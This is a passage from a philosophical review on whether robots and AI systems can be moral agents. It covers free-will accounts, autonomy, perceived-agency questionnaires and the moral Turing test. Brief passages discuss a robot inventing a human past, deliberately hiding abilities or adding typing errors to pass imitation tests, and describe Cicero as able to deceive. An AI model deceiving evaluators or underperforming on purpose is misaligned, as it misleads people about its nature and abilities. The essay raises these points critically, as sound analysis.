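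Predictability does not count against free will on List's account. His friends know that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he still chooses it. A system also does not need to act unprompted. List compares a system that waits for instructions to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant.

List attributes free will to a system only where treating it as a choosing agent gives a clearly better explanation of what it does. A chess computer compares moves and picks the best, but, as with a thermostat, a rule that mentions no goals explains this just as well. A medication robot with a fixed table of limits would not qualify either, but one that learnt from thousands of cases might, if nobody could give a workable explanation of its conduct without mentioning its beliefs and goals.

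The quality of people's explanations depends partly on how much they know, so better tools for inspecting neural networks could weaken the case for a robot's free will without changing the robot. List can accept this because he treats an explanation's success as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent. He compares that success to a driving licence, which is a sign that someone can drive.

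Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, allows that a robot can be an agent even if its behaviour can be explained mechanically. In Hooker's example, a household robot leaves the dishes unwashed and explains that its joints are rusting and that its mechanic told it to avoid water. If the robot can regularly give reasons like these that make sense of its behaviour, its owner can regard it as an agent, even if the owner could calculate its every move from the code. A fairly simple robot might therefore be an agent for Hooker but not for List. However, Hooker also argues that unethical behaviour rests on incoherent reasons and so is not action at all. This implies that no agent can act wrongly, which makes the theory of little use for identifying robots capable of wrongdoing.

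List says his conditions capture a common-sense understanding of free will. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* cites research by Shepherd in which people attributed free will to a robot only if they thought it was conscious. This counts against List's claim about common sense, but people could be wrong about what free will requires. List thinks consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will.

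Free will is also not enough for responsibility on his account. Great apes probably meet all three conditions but largely lack the capacity for moral thought. A researcher could therefore use the conditions as part of a measure of moral agency, but would still need to test whether the robot understands moral reasons.

### Voyager and the assassin drone

List sets out criteria but does not try to settle whether any existing AI system meets them. Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, argued in 2025 that some already do. According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he combined List's conditions with Dennett's intentional stance to define "functional free will". An entity has it if observers can understand and predict what it does only by assuming that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

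Martela argues that the only workable explanation of two agents, Voyager and Spitenik, involves functional free will. Voyager uses a language model to play the computer game Minecraft. According to *Voyager* (2023), it works through an automatic curriculum of tasks, builds a library of skills, and corrects its attempts using feedback from the game, error messages and its own checks. Spitenik is Martela's fictitious assassin drone, with the cognitive abilities of present-day unmanned aircraft. Martela argues that the same conclusion applies broadly to current agents built on language models. He does not claim that any of these agents are conscious, or that their intentions change the physical chain of causes.

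Voyager is better evidence than Spitenik because it is a real system. Saying that it is digging because it needs iron for a pickaxe explains its behavior more usefully than listing the model's calculations. Spitenik is an imagined drone, so it illustrates the theory without showing that any real drone fits it.

Neither case tells us much about moral agency. Voyager had hardly any moral reasons to respond to in Minecraft, and Martela says that AI has no moral compass unless somebody programs one. He suggests in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* that responsibility may move from developers to AI agents, but he accepts that free will is not sufficient for responsibility. On his account, then, showing that the medication robot had functional free will would not relieve its makers of any responsibility.

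List agrees with much of this but rejects the label "functional" because he thinks it suggests a lesser version of some physical free will. In his view, free will belongs only to agents as agents.

### Autonomy for engineers and for philosophers

Engineers call a machine autonomous if it runs without a person controlling it at the time. A medication robot that finished thirty night shifts without help would be highly autonomous in this sense. Philosophers usually use "autonomy" to mean self-rule. The robot did not decide to deliver drugs, and it may be unable to ask whether punctuality matters more than patients. Gudmunsen notes that drones and driverless vehicles are called autonomous only in the engineer's sense. Floridi and Sanders's criterion for autonomy, which a pendulum meets, is weaker than either. Anyone who lists "autonomy" among a robot's scores therefore has to specify which kind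 they mean.

Formosa and colleagues place the two main senses of autonomy at opposite ends of a spectrum, and put current AI near the engineer's end. They say a fully autonomous agent must set and revise its own goals and have worthwhile options. In an example they borrow from Joseph Raz, a man stuck in a pit can decide only whether to drink his drop of water now or later, so he is hardly directing his own life. A fully autonomous agent must also be able to examine its values critically and change them, which requires some self-awareness and attitudes such as self-respect.

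Formosa and colleagues think current systems have none of this. A language model can produce the sentence "I respect myself" without respecting itself. Its values come from training data and human feedback, and it cannot reflect on and revise them, so they compare it to a person shaped by an oppressive upbringing.

Their picture of language models as purely reactive fits a chatbot better than it fits Voyager, which picks its own next task and learns from failure. But Voyager was given its overall aim, which *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) describes as "discovering as many diverse things as possible". Finding a new kind of block does not lead Voyager to reassess that aim. Martela can therefore agree with Formosa and colleagues about much of what Voyager does, but disagree with them about how much self-direction to require.

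Full autonomy is probably too much to demand of every moral agent. A man who has never questioned the values he grew up with still does wrong when he robs someone. Formosa and colleagues do not rule out limited moral agents that lack consciousness. They think the most promising design is a hybrid in which ethical principles guide what the system learns from examples. The system would also have to handle a wide range of new cases. A toaster that reasoned its way to a duty to warn people about its hot surface could still do little except make toast and switch on a light. The researchers add that even in a more capable system, apparent moral deliberation might be only sophisticated pattern matching.

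### Values that somebody else built in

A robot might respond to reasons very well, but only because its designers made it that way. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that this alone prevents it from being responsible. Gudmunsen explains that they object because other agents gave the robot its character, not because causes determine what it does, since they accept that people can be responsible in a deterministic world.

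The argument draws on stories about manipulation. In one by Alfred Mele, Ann is a philosopher who loves hard work, and Beth is a colleague who prefers a more varied life. Their dean hires scientists to secretly rewire Beth so that she acquires Ann's values and wholeheartedly approves of them. Many people think Ann's devotion to work is her own but Beth's is not, even though the two would now answer any questionnaire the same way and behave alike in any test.

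Philosophers such as Frankfurt and Gary Watson accept that Beth is free, because they judge her freedom by what she is like now, not how she became that way. Fischer thinks her history matters too, and that the process behind her choices is not her own because the scientists put it there in place of hers.

A robot usually has no earlier character for its designers to override, so it more closely resembles the people in two other stories, who were designed or programmed from the start. Mele also imagines Diana, who knows the laws of a deterministic universe and assembles a fertilised egg so that the resulting man, Ernie, will do exactly what she wants thirty years later. Derk Pereboom describes Plum, whom neuroscientists program at the start of his life to reason selfishly, which eventually leads him to commit a murder. Pereboom says that Plum is not responsible, whether the programming took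 place seconds or decades before the crime. Fischer disagrees, because he thinks this way of reasoning is Plum's own, since Plum has never had another.

Fischer's answer would support the case for robot moral agency, and many writers on machine ethics say something similar. People did not choose their genes or upbringing either, so a rule that excludes robots because something else made them seems to exclude people too. Gudmunsen thinks robots differ from people in a relevant way, because what a designed robot does can be traced to another agent's action.

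Gudmunsen states the difference precisely by adapting an idea from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. The causal source of an action is whichever earlier factor has the strongest and most stable connection with it. If you travel home, the source is normally your decision, because you would not have gone without it, and with it you would still have gone in many other circumstances. If a determined kidnapper was going to take you home whatever you decided, the source is the kidnapper. Gudmunsen holds that an agent is not autonomous in doing something, and cannot be responsible for it, if the source is another agent's action. Ordinary parents pass on genes and habits, but few of them control their children's actions closely enough to be the source of those actions.

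The condition has an odd consequence if Beth instead acquires Ann's values by passing through a natural electrical field. Mele thinks this would undermine her autonomy just as the scientists' intervention did. Gudmunsen accepts that it would not, because no agent caused the change. On his view, two women could acquire identical new values without asking for them, and only the one changed by the field rather than by scientists would be responsible for acting on them.

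Gudmunsen concludes that no existing artificial system meets the condition, not even those that learn. Artificial organisms that evolve would be a better prospect, because evolutionary forces rather than designers would be the source of what they do. A robot given randomly generated desires might also meet the condition, but Gudmunsen doubts that it would be a coherent agent.

The conclusion about learning systems seems too quick. Suppose the medication robot learns from blood tests that elderly patients clear a sedative slowly, and starts withholding the second dose. Its designers chose the learning method, but a robot by other designers would probably have learnt the same thing, while one that treated patients with different kidneys would not, so the kidneys look like a more stable cause than the designers. Gudmunsen could reply that the designers gave the robot its aim of protecting patients,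 which matters more than what it learnt. This is plausible for the sedative, but less so when a robot learns to do something its designers would have tried to prevent.

An agent may be able to act wrongly even if its design rules out responsibility. If the rewired Beth, in her new enthusiasm for work, publishes a student's ideas as her own, we can naturally excuse her and still say that she wronged the student. Gudmunsen makes responsibility a condition of moral agency and so cannot count a designed robot as a moral agent just because it can act wrongly. Someone who separates responsibility from moral agency, as Semler does with her category of agents that can act wrongly, could.

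A researcher who thinks that history matters cannot check an agent's history by replaying orders, since Ann and Beth would respond identically. This is easier to check in robots than in people, because a robot's makers can keep a record of how it was trained. The hospital could ask the manufacturer which of the robot's priorities an engineer wrote down, which came from pharmacists' corrections and which it learned from patients' results, and file the answers with the scores.

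## Questionnaires that measure how people see robots

After a few weeks of working beside the medication robot, a nurse will have a view on whether it can do wrong and whether it deserves blame for a missed dose, even though she will probably never read its training records. Questionnaires on perceived moral agency measure views like hers. Researchers therefore do not need to know whether the robot is conscious, but they have to decide whether to ask what she thinks about its mind.

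### Banks's Perceived Moral Agency scale

Jaime Banks, who studies how people judge social robots, published the Perceived Moral Agency (PMA) scale in 2019 for use with both humans and machines. Its entry in the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires about robots, lists ten items on two dimensions, morality and dependency.

Six of the items concern morality, including moral reasoning and moral intuition. The other four concern dependency on programming or human control. Banks wrote the dependency items by reversing statements about autonomy and intentionality, so someone who agrees with them is denying that the robot has agency.

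The scale therefore includes two of the properties that Kim and colleagues' framework leaves out. It includes intentionality explicitly and free will implicitly, through the idea that an entity that relies on its programming lacks agency. List and Fischer would both dispute that idea. A nurse might likewise say that the robot depends entirely on its program but still did wrong when it skipped a patient.

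Suppose she gives the robot 6 out of 7 on every morality item and 7 out of 7 on every dependency item. If a researcher reverses the dependency answers, so that each 7 becomes a 1, and averages all ten answers, the robot scores 4. A colleague who answered 4 throughout, perhaps because he had no opinion, would give it the same score. Researchers should therefore report the two dimensions separately.

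People answer the morality items much more consistently than the dependency items. The usual measure of consistency is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who score high on one item score high on the others. Among 402 Americans who watched a human or a robot respond to moral dilemmas on video, alpha was 0.95 for morality and 0.73 for dependency. If the *k* items in a scale vary equally and have an average correlation of *r*, then:

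$$\alpha=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

The average correlation works out to about 0.76 among the morality items and 0.40 among the dependency items. The dependency items have a lower alpha partly because there are only four of them, but six items with an average correlation of 0.40 would still have an alpha of only about 0.80. The dependency items may correlate less strongly because people don't treat autonomy and intentionality as the same thing.

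According to the HRI Scale Database, Banks's scale meets 11 of the database's 13 guidelines for developing a scale, including tests of reliability and validity. It misses the other two because Banks tested the initial items on fewer than ten people per item and did not report how closely every item was related to its dimension.

Later research provides some evidence that the scale measures what it should. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) used a separate 12-item measure, with one moral and one immoral action for each of six areas of morality. People who thought a chatbot was more capable of moral actions also rated it higher on Banks's scale. The correlation was 0.65, which is evidence of what psychologists call convergent validity.

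The immoral actions are a bigger problem for Banks's scale, correlating with it at −0.56 for the chatbot and −0.58 for a human assistant. A moral agent can do wrong as well as right, so thinking an agent capable of wrongdoing should not make people rate its moral agency lower. The most likely explanation is that the scale partly measures how good people think the agent is. If a hospital used the scale before and after a robot made a serious error, a drop in scores might lead it to conclude that its nurses no longer saw the robot as a moral agent, when they had only come to see it as a bad moral agent.

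### Trafton and colleagues' Perceived Agency scale

Trafton, McCurry, Zish and Frazier published a scale for perceived agency in 2024. By their definition, people perceive agency in an entity when its actions seem to come mainly from its own thoughts and feelings and less from its surroundings. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024) lists 13 scored items and an attention-check question.

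Several items ask about intentional states, such as whether the entity "has goals", can create new goals and "wanted to perform these actions". Others ask whether it can adapt to different situations and change its behaviour according to how people treat it. The last two ask people to imagine how well the entity would act in a local theatre production, and how well it would plan, cook and host a dinner party for their friends.

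No item on the scale mentions right or wrong. A rater could give a charming fraudster full marks and a conscientious medication robot a low score because it can't cook. That is reasonable for a scale of general agency, which should give flexible agents higher scores, but a researcher could not use it alone to measure perceived moral agency. The scale meets all 13 of the HRI Scale Database's guidelines, which shows that its developers worked carefully, but meeting them doesn't make it suitable for every purpose.

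Feelings are part of the definition, but the only item about emotion asks whether the entity "can show emotions to other people". A nurse who thinks a delivery robot feels nothing could still agree, because its screen displays a sad face when a delivery is late. Her answer would raise the robot's agency score, but the researcher couldn't tell from it whether she thinks the robot has feelings.

### The MIAA and AAI scales

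Kim and colleagues reviewed three perspectives on robot moral agency before proposing their own framework. They ask in their subtitle whether moral agency is a "cognitive construct or ontological state", that is, something in the minds of people who deal with a robot or a fact about the robot.

Tom Williams, a co-author of the paper, has since worked with Nathanael Parra on questionnaires based on the framework. In *Applying Dempster Shafer theory to validate AAI Scales*, Parra and Williams (2025) describe the MIAA scales, which separately measure the capacity for moral action, interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. The last three are Floridi and Sanders's criteria for agency, and a poster from the same project uses only those three, calling them the AAI scales. Parra and Williams argue that existing scales fail to distinguish being an agent from appearing agent-like, and so do not match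 the philosophical literature.

Parra and Williams's own method also relies on appearances. According to their poster, participants watch videos of Nao, a small humanoid robot, and rate it on each criterion. They then consider a scenario in which the robot has harmed people, and rate how much moral agency or responsibility it should bear.

One advantage of the new scales is that researchers could find out how often viewers are right, since an engineer can check whether Nao changes its state without a stimulus. They could not do the same for an item such as "wanted to perform these actions" until philosophers agreed on what wanting is. But the ratings are still perceptions. If a hidden operator controlled Nao, viewers might still rate it as highly autonomous, as SnackBot's customers might have done. The ratings could at best show whether Nao is an agent at what Jackson and Williams call the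 user's level, and a few short videos may not show viewers whether a robot's rules have changed. Parra and Williams describe their aim as assessing people's perceptions, so their criticism of older scales also applies to their own whenever someone treats the scores as measuring the robot itself.

An experiment from Williams's laboratory shows how much the way a robot talks can affect such ratings. In *Toward RAPS* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2024), 76 people played a game with a remote robot that collected resources for them. The robot could always choose the next resource itself, but in some games it asked the player to choose from three, in others it proposed one and asked for approval, and in the rest it announced its choice. Its average ratings on a 15-item scale of perceived autonomy were 4.10, 4.43 and 4.86 out of 7, respectively.

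Players did have more control when the robot asked them to choose, so they were not simply fooled. But they rated what the robot did in that game, which was less than it could do. A nurse would probably see a medication robot as less autonomous if it asked "Shall I hold this drug?" just to keep her alert than if it held drugs without asking.

The items in *Toward RAPS* also show how the word "autonomous" can bring back excluded properties. They include "The robot has the intent to achieve goals" and "The robot makes its own choices". Floridi and Sanders mean something much weaker by autonomy. If a questionnaire asks only whether Nao is autonomous, most people will probably think of choices and intentions. To match Floridi and Sanders's criterion, an item would have to avoid the word "autonomous" and ask whether Nao ever does anything without a stimulus.

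The April 2025 abstract lists validation as still in progress, and neither it nor the poster reports any validation results. The poster describes a plan to compare each participant's combined score on the three criteria with their rating of moral agency or responsibility. That comparison could show that people who see a robot as adaptable also hold it responsible. It would be a poor test of Floridi and Sanders's theory, in which a robot can meet all the criteria without being responsible for anything. A participant who gave Nao the top score on all three criteria but no responsibility would be agreeing with that theory.

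### Combining the ratings

Parra and Williams combine the ratings using Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical method for reasoning from incomplete evidence. It divides a person's judgement of a claim into shares for "yes", "no" and "don't know". Ordinary probability has no share for "don't know", so someone who is 60 per cent sure that a robot is adaptable must be 40 per cent sure that it isn't. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the "belief" in a claim is the share that supports it. Its "plausibility" is the share that doesn't count against it, which is the belief plus the "don't know" share.

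Parra and Williams convert each answer on an agree-disagree scale into these three shares. The closer an answer is to the middle of the scale, the larger the "don't know" share. They then use a logical rule for "and", because a robot must meet every criterion to count as a moral agent.

Suppose a nurse's answers about the medication robot produce the following shares. The numbers are invented.

| Criterion | For | Against | Don't know | Plausibility |
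|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Interactivity | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Adaptability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Capacity for moral action | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the four criteria are independent, the researcher multiplies the beliefs together and, separately, the plausibilities:

$$\text{Belief}=0.7\times0.8\times0.4\times0.6\approx0.13$$

$$\text{Plausibility}=0.9\times0.9\times0.7\times0.8\approx0.45$$

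The nurse's answers therefore give 0.13 in support of the claim that the robot meets all four criteria and about 0.55 against it. The remaining 0.32, the gap between belief and plausibility, covers the cases in which she has not ruled out any criterion but is unsure about at least one. A single probability, such as 0.3, would not distinguish a nurse who had watched the robot closely and had mixed evidence from one who had hardly seen it.

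The researcher can also use the gap to decide what to find out next. If the nurse watched the robot learn from a correction and moved her whole "don't know" share on adaptability to "for", belief would rise to 0.24 and plausibility would stay at 0.45. If she saw it repeat the same error and moved that share to "against", belief would stay at 0.13 and plausibility would fall to 0.26.

Averaging the four beliefs would give a much higher score, 0.63, because high ratings for interactivity would make up for doubts about adaptability. Multiplication prevents this, which is right if every criterion is necessary. It also makes the result depend heavily on the number of criteria. On the three AAI criteria alone, the same nurse's answers give a belief of 0.22 and a plausibility of 0.57, so AAI and MIAA scores are not directly comparable.

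Independence is a strong assumption, because one overall impression of a robot can influence every answer. In *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, Banks told 422 people something positive or negative about a humanoid robot's mind, moral agency, moral patiency or trustworthiness. Some read, for example, that it had no authentic intelligence. Everyone then watched a video of the robot introducing itself and rated all four attributes. Positive statements tended to raise the ratings and negative ones to lower them, and the attribute described made no clear difference.

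If judgements of the four MIAA criteria are similarly correlated, multiplying them counts the same doubt several times. If the nurse's doubts about the criteria overlap as much as possible, her belief that all four hold equals her lowest single belief, 0.4, and the plausibility is 0.7. The same answers can therefore give a belief of 0.13 or 0.4, depending on what the researcher assumes about the overlap before looking at them.

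Converting answers into shares also requires judging what a middle answer means. A nurse who marks the middle of the scale for adaptability may mean that she doesn't know whether the robot learns, or that she is quite sure it learns a little. Parra and Williams's method treats both as uncertainty. A separate "don't know" box would let the researcher distinguish them.

### What people attribute to AI systems

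Although the MIAA scales have no published results, other surveys show how much agency, feeling and moral agency people attribute to real systems. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, 975 people in the United States each saw short descriptions and pictures of about half of 26 entities, 14 of which were AI systems. They rated each entity's agency by its planning and self-control, and its experience by its capacity for pain and pleasure. The table shows average ratings out of 100:

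| | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy: 21.85 | Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy: 39.42 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Roomba, a vacuum cleaner: 4.86 | Jennie: 16.87 | 96.93 |
| Moral agency | Roomba: 23.20 | Tesla's Full Self-Driving car: 54.58 | 94.28 |

People attributed about as much experience to ChatGPT as to a rock, but about as much moral agency as to a cat. The Tesla's moral agency rating was about the same as a chimpanzee's. Cicero, which can negotiate and deceive, had the highest agency rating of the 14 systems but one of the lowest moral agency ratings.

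Perceived mind did predict perceived moral agency, though not very well. For the AI systems, the statistical model was roughly:

$$\text{moral agency}=31.5+0.28\times\text{agency}+0.26\times\text{experience}$$

A ten-point increase in experience scores was associated with a 2.6-point increase in moral agency scores, almost the same as for agency. Agency and experience together explained only 11 per cent of the variation in moral agency scores. Among the entities that were not AI systems, experience made practically no difference after controlling for agency.

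This model predicts a moral agency score of 31.5 even for an AI system that seemed to have no mind at all. Many people may think that something without a mind can do wrong, or they may have answered a slightly different question. One of the two items asks how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and someone could give a high answer for a car simply because crashes are terrible. Even a plate scored 9.33. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* suggests that the Tesla may have been rated highly because of how severe the harm it can do is. It also acknowledges that two items cannot fully separate blaming a machine from blaming its makers, although a further analysis suggested that this confusion was unlikely to explain the results.

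Noh's (2025) meta-analysis of psychological experiments, *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, found that people treat some real AI systems as moral agents even when they don't attribute consciousness or free will to them. People who hold such a system responsible also hold its users, programmers and manufacturers responsible, even if they think those people did nothing wrong. Similarly, *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* concludes from 36 studies that people attribute an "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency to machines.

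This is consistent with the finding that experience predicts moral agency, because a property can raise people's ratings without being one they require. The evidence counts against the claim that the ordinary concept of a moral agent plainly excludes machines without consciousness. But it doesn't show that the ordinary concept is correct, and Himma or Véliz could reply that people are speaking loosely, as they do when they blame a car for not starting.

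Noh's result about makers and users matters for how researchers word their questions. Nurses may blame both the medication robot and the people behind it, and researchers will find this out only by asking about each party. If a survey asks only how responsible the robot is, researchers might take a high rating to mean that nurses have stopped blaming the people.

### Perceived mind and blame

Some experiments have found that people hold a machine more responsible when they see more of a mind in it. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* cites research in which people assigned robots more responsibility for decisions in moral dilemmas if they thought the robots had more agency or more experience. It also cites research in which people held crime-prediction systems more responsible when the systems were more autonomous.

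*People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) reports a more direct test, in three experiments that varied how emotional a robot seemed. A Nao robot told people about a runaway mine train. The robot could have diverted the train and killed one miner, but it did nothing and four died. One version of the robot reported this flatly. The other looked down, turned its eyes blue and said it felt guilty and ashamed. People then rated the robot's mind and said how much blame and punishment it deserved.

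Participants rated the emotional robot as better able to feel, as the researchers intended, but also as more agentic, meaning better able to think and plan. In the first experiment, with 108 Americans, its agency rating was 5.08 out of 7, against 3.95 for the unemotional robot, and the differences were similar in the other two experiments. Both robots had made the same decision, so the higher agency ratings came from a few lines of scripted remorse.

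The results for blame and punishment were less consistent. In the first experiment, people who thought the robot could feel more wanted to punish it more, but this was clear only after the analysis accounted for whether they would have diverted the train themselves. The link with blame was barely statistically significant. In the second, with 106 Dutch participants, perceived feeling again predicted punishment, but it did not predict blame, and its link with punishment depended on how much agency people saw in the robot. Lee and colleagues interpret this to mean that people are more willing to punish a robot that seems not to feel. In the third, 106 people met the robot in a laboratory, and neither perceived agency nor perceived feeling predicted blame or punishment.

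These experiments therefore don't clearly show whether seeing feelings in a robot makes people harsher or more lenient. A robot's remorse could make people harsher by suggesting that it is the sort of thing that can be guilty, but it could also make them more lenient, because remorse makes a human wrongdoer seem to need less punishment. An experimenter could separate the two effects by having the robot express an emotion unrelated to its mistake, such as enjoyment of music.

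In Banks's research, judgements of mind, moral agency, patiency and trust were correlated online but no longer formed a stable pattern when people met a robot in person. A hospital should therefore be cautious about using online surveys to predict how nurses will react to a robot they work with every day.

Measures of perceived mind can include moral judgements, which makes it too easy for them to predict blame. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) varied its descriptions of machines to change how much agency and experience people saw in them. To check that this had worked, the researchers measured perceived agency by asking people to rate the machines' self-restraint, memory and ability to tell right from wrong. But telling right from wrong is a large part of moral agency. If a measure of agency includes it, the measure may predict moral judgement partly because people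 answer similar questions consistently.

### When to ask about a robot's mind

The same difficulty arises when a questionnaire includes items about mind in its score for perceived moral agency. Researchers could not use such a score to test whether people think moral agency requires a mind, because the score would already include answers about mind. Noh's finding that people separate moral agency from mind was possible only because experiments had measured the two separately. To study how they are related, researchers need questions about mind, but they have to keep them out of the moral agency score.

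A hospital might instead ask about a robot's mind to predict whom nurses will blame for mistakes. It could survey nurses who have worked with its medication robot for a month, asking whether the robot can do wrong, whether it has feelings and whether it makes its own choices. After the next missed dose, it could ask them how much blame the robot, the pharmacist, the manufacturer and the hospital each deserve. Suppose answers to the first question alone explain 30 per cent of the variation in how much nurses blame the robot. If adding the questions about feelings and choices raises this only to 31 per cent, the hospital can drop them to shorten the survey, but they are worth keeping if the figure rises to 45 per cent and does so again with nurses on another ward.

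The wording should match what the hospital wants to know. "The robot shows emotions" measures what nurses have noticed about its display, while "the robot can suffer" measures what they believe about its experience. Nurses who agree that "the robot depends on its programming" could mean that it is not to blame, or only that it is a computer. Before using that item, the hospital could ask a few nurses to explain their answers aloud, and replace it if they were evenly split between the two meanings.

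## Tests of moral behaviour and moral reasoning

A questionnaire gives a hospital evidence about its nurses' opinions. To find out how well the medication robot handles moral matters, the hospital has to test the robot itself, by asking it moral questions or giving it decisions to make. Neither method requires the hospital to decide whether the robot has a mind. How much a good result shows depends on the test, and the best-known one mostly measures whether a machine sounds like a person.

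### The moral Turing test

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the moral Turing test in 2000. In Turing's original game, a judge holds a written conversation with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Their version restricts the conversation to morality. If judges cannot identify the machine more often than by guessing, it counts as a moral agent by this criterion, as Stahl (2004) reports in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*.

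The proposal avoids disagreements about ethics. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant might dispute whether the machine's answers were right, but could still agree that neither had been able to tell the machine from the person.

A machine can also fail this test by giving better answers than the person. Allen and his colleagues therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge decides whose answers are more moral, and the machine passes if its answers are at least as good as the person's. This solves the problem, but it brings back the disagreements about ethics, because the judge now needs a view of what a good moral answer is.

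In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object to any moral evaluation based on imitation. They argue that the test is vulnerable to deception, inadequate reasoning, and moral performance below what the system is capable of. The medication robot would have a better chance of passing if it invented a childhood and claimed that it lay awake after its last mistake. If it could check a prescription against every known drug interaction in a second, it would have to hide this ability, and perhaps overlook a few interactions as a tired pharmacist might. A judge who read the whole conversation would learn very little about how the robot decides to withhold a drug.

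Arnold and Scheutz would replace the test with verification. Designers would make the system's decision process transparent and its norms explicit, so that an inspector could check in advance how it will behave. This suits a robot whose engineers wrote its norms down, but a large neural network contains no written list of norms, so an inspector would have to change its inputs or internal states and observe what it does.

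Stahl instead doubts that a computer could pass. He distinguishes data from information, which is data with meaning, and argues that moral judgement needs information. Suppose someone pushes an old lady off the pavement into the road. A skater may have been about to hit her, she may have asked for the push, or the person who pushed her may have wanted a lorry to run her over. Any real situation contains endless facts like these, and no algorithm settles in advance which ones matter. People can pick out the relevant facts because they take part in the situation. Stahl thinks computers cannot, because they do not grasp what the data mean. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that the meaning of a word lies in its use, so a machine would have to take part in using and developing a language to understand it. He suggests that this would require a body, an ability to learn, and something like a human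 upbringing.

Stahl limited the claim to the computers of the time and called the question basically empirical. Language models can now generate fluent discussion of the old lady, including questions about why she was pushed. Either they grasp meaning in Stahl's sense, or a machine can converse competently about morality without grasping it, and the conversation alone cannot show which. His argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what moral agency requires than as a prediction about how computers will do on the test.

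Another of his objections remains strong. He says that even if a computer convinced the judge that it could reason morally, this would show little about whether it acts morally. The same is true of people, since someone who speaks eloquently about honesty may cheat on his taxes.

Philosophers still disagree about the test. Bohn defends it in *The Moral Turing Test* and published a further defence in 2025, after Diane Proudfoot compared it with Turing's own test.

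### GPT-4 against philosophy students

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried modified forms of both versions on GPT-4, then one of the most powerful language models. They knew of no earlier systematic attempt. They gave 68 introductory philosophy undergraduates ten short descriptions of bad behaviour, some of which harmed someone and some of which only broke a convention. The students briefly explained why each act was or was not wrong, and raters selected the best answer to each question. GPT-4 answered the same ten questions, with a limit of 600 characters because its first attempts were much longer than the students' answers.

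The final sample of judges was 286 American adults. They compared pairs of answers without knowing that a computer had written one answer in each pair. They chose, for example, which author was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more. The researchers then told them about the computer and asked them to identify its answers.

The judges preferred GPT-4's answers on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness, which is consistent with passing the comparative version. But they identified its answers significantly more often than chance, so it failed the original version. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the judges may have recognised its answers because they seemed better than a person's, a drawback Allen and his colleagues had foreseen. Length is another possible clue, since GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. The researchers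 also had not asked GPT-4 to pretend to be human.

The experiment shows that a 2023 model could write a paragraph about right and wrong that most people preferred to a good student's, but it shows much less about moral competence. The judges could not question either author, and someone who called an author virtuous might have based that judgement on only a few lines about an armed robbery. In that respect, the ratings resemble those from a scale of perceived moral agency.

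Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) later studied, in *A moral Turing test*, which features of an answer judges rely on. They used two models older than GPT-4 and paid 153 judges for each correct identification. The judges were right 64 per cent of the time about the less advanced model and 71 per cent about the more advanced one. Their guesses depended on an answer's length, typing errors and use of the first person. A machine could therefore do better on the test by adding typing errors, without improving its moral reasoning.

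Judges also agreed less with answers they thought a machine had written, whether or not it had. Yet in the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with the machines' answers than with the humans'. A comparative test that reveals which answers come from the machine will therefore partly measure what people think of machines.

### Components of moral competence

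A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show which moral abilities a machine has. Malle and Scheutz reject any single criterion of success, so a tester using their five components of moral competence would report a separate result for each.

The first component is a system of norms. A robot shows some mastery of norms if it knows which ones apply in which context, can learn new ones, and can rank them flexibly. On a hospital ward, for example, a robot should deliver drugs on time and let patients sleep, and which matters more depends on the drug. The robot also needs a vocabulary for norms, their violation, and responses such as blaming, excusing and forgiving.

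Moral cognition starts with detecting norm violations. To assign blame, the robot must also consider who caused the harm, whether they meant to, and what they could have done differently. Moral decision making is a further ability. Malle and Scheutz note that young children can spot many violations but still have trouble fitting norms into their own plans. In moral communication, people expect reasons for intentional acts and causes for accidents. A robot that withholds a drug should give a reason, such as "The chart lists an allergy", and a robot that drops one should give a cause, such as "My wheel caught on the sill".

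Malle and Scheutz place affect alongside moral cognition, but they say that people can make moral judgements with very little affect and that no compelling evidence shows it to be necessary. They think a robot's lack of emotional responses will matter little to its judgements if the robot is sensitive to the right information, such as how severe a violation was and whether it was intentional.

A lack of feelings could matter a good deal to how a robot expresses moral judgements. A robot that coldly announced that a man deserved a significant amount of blame for hitting a child in the face could upset the people around it, because they expect a member of their community to show concern or outrage. Malle and Scheutz therefore think robots may need to vary how intensely they express moral criticism.

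They treat caring in a similar way. They argue against the view that a moral robot must feel other people's pain, since someone might feel it and still act badly. If a robot reliably reduced pain by some other means, such as carefully considering people's emotional states, few people would deny that it was acting morally. Designers should find out which behaviours people take as signs of caring, such as giving someone priority and helping them, and build those into robots. For a framework based on what people expect of one another, reliable help may be enough, even if Véliz is right that a robot without feelings cannot care.

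A hospital can focus on the parts of the profile that matter for a particular task. It would look mainly at norms and decisions when deciding whether the robot may withhold drugs at night. It would need to test communication more thoroughly before letting the robot explain a refusal to a frightened patient.

### Right answers from the wrong process

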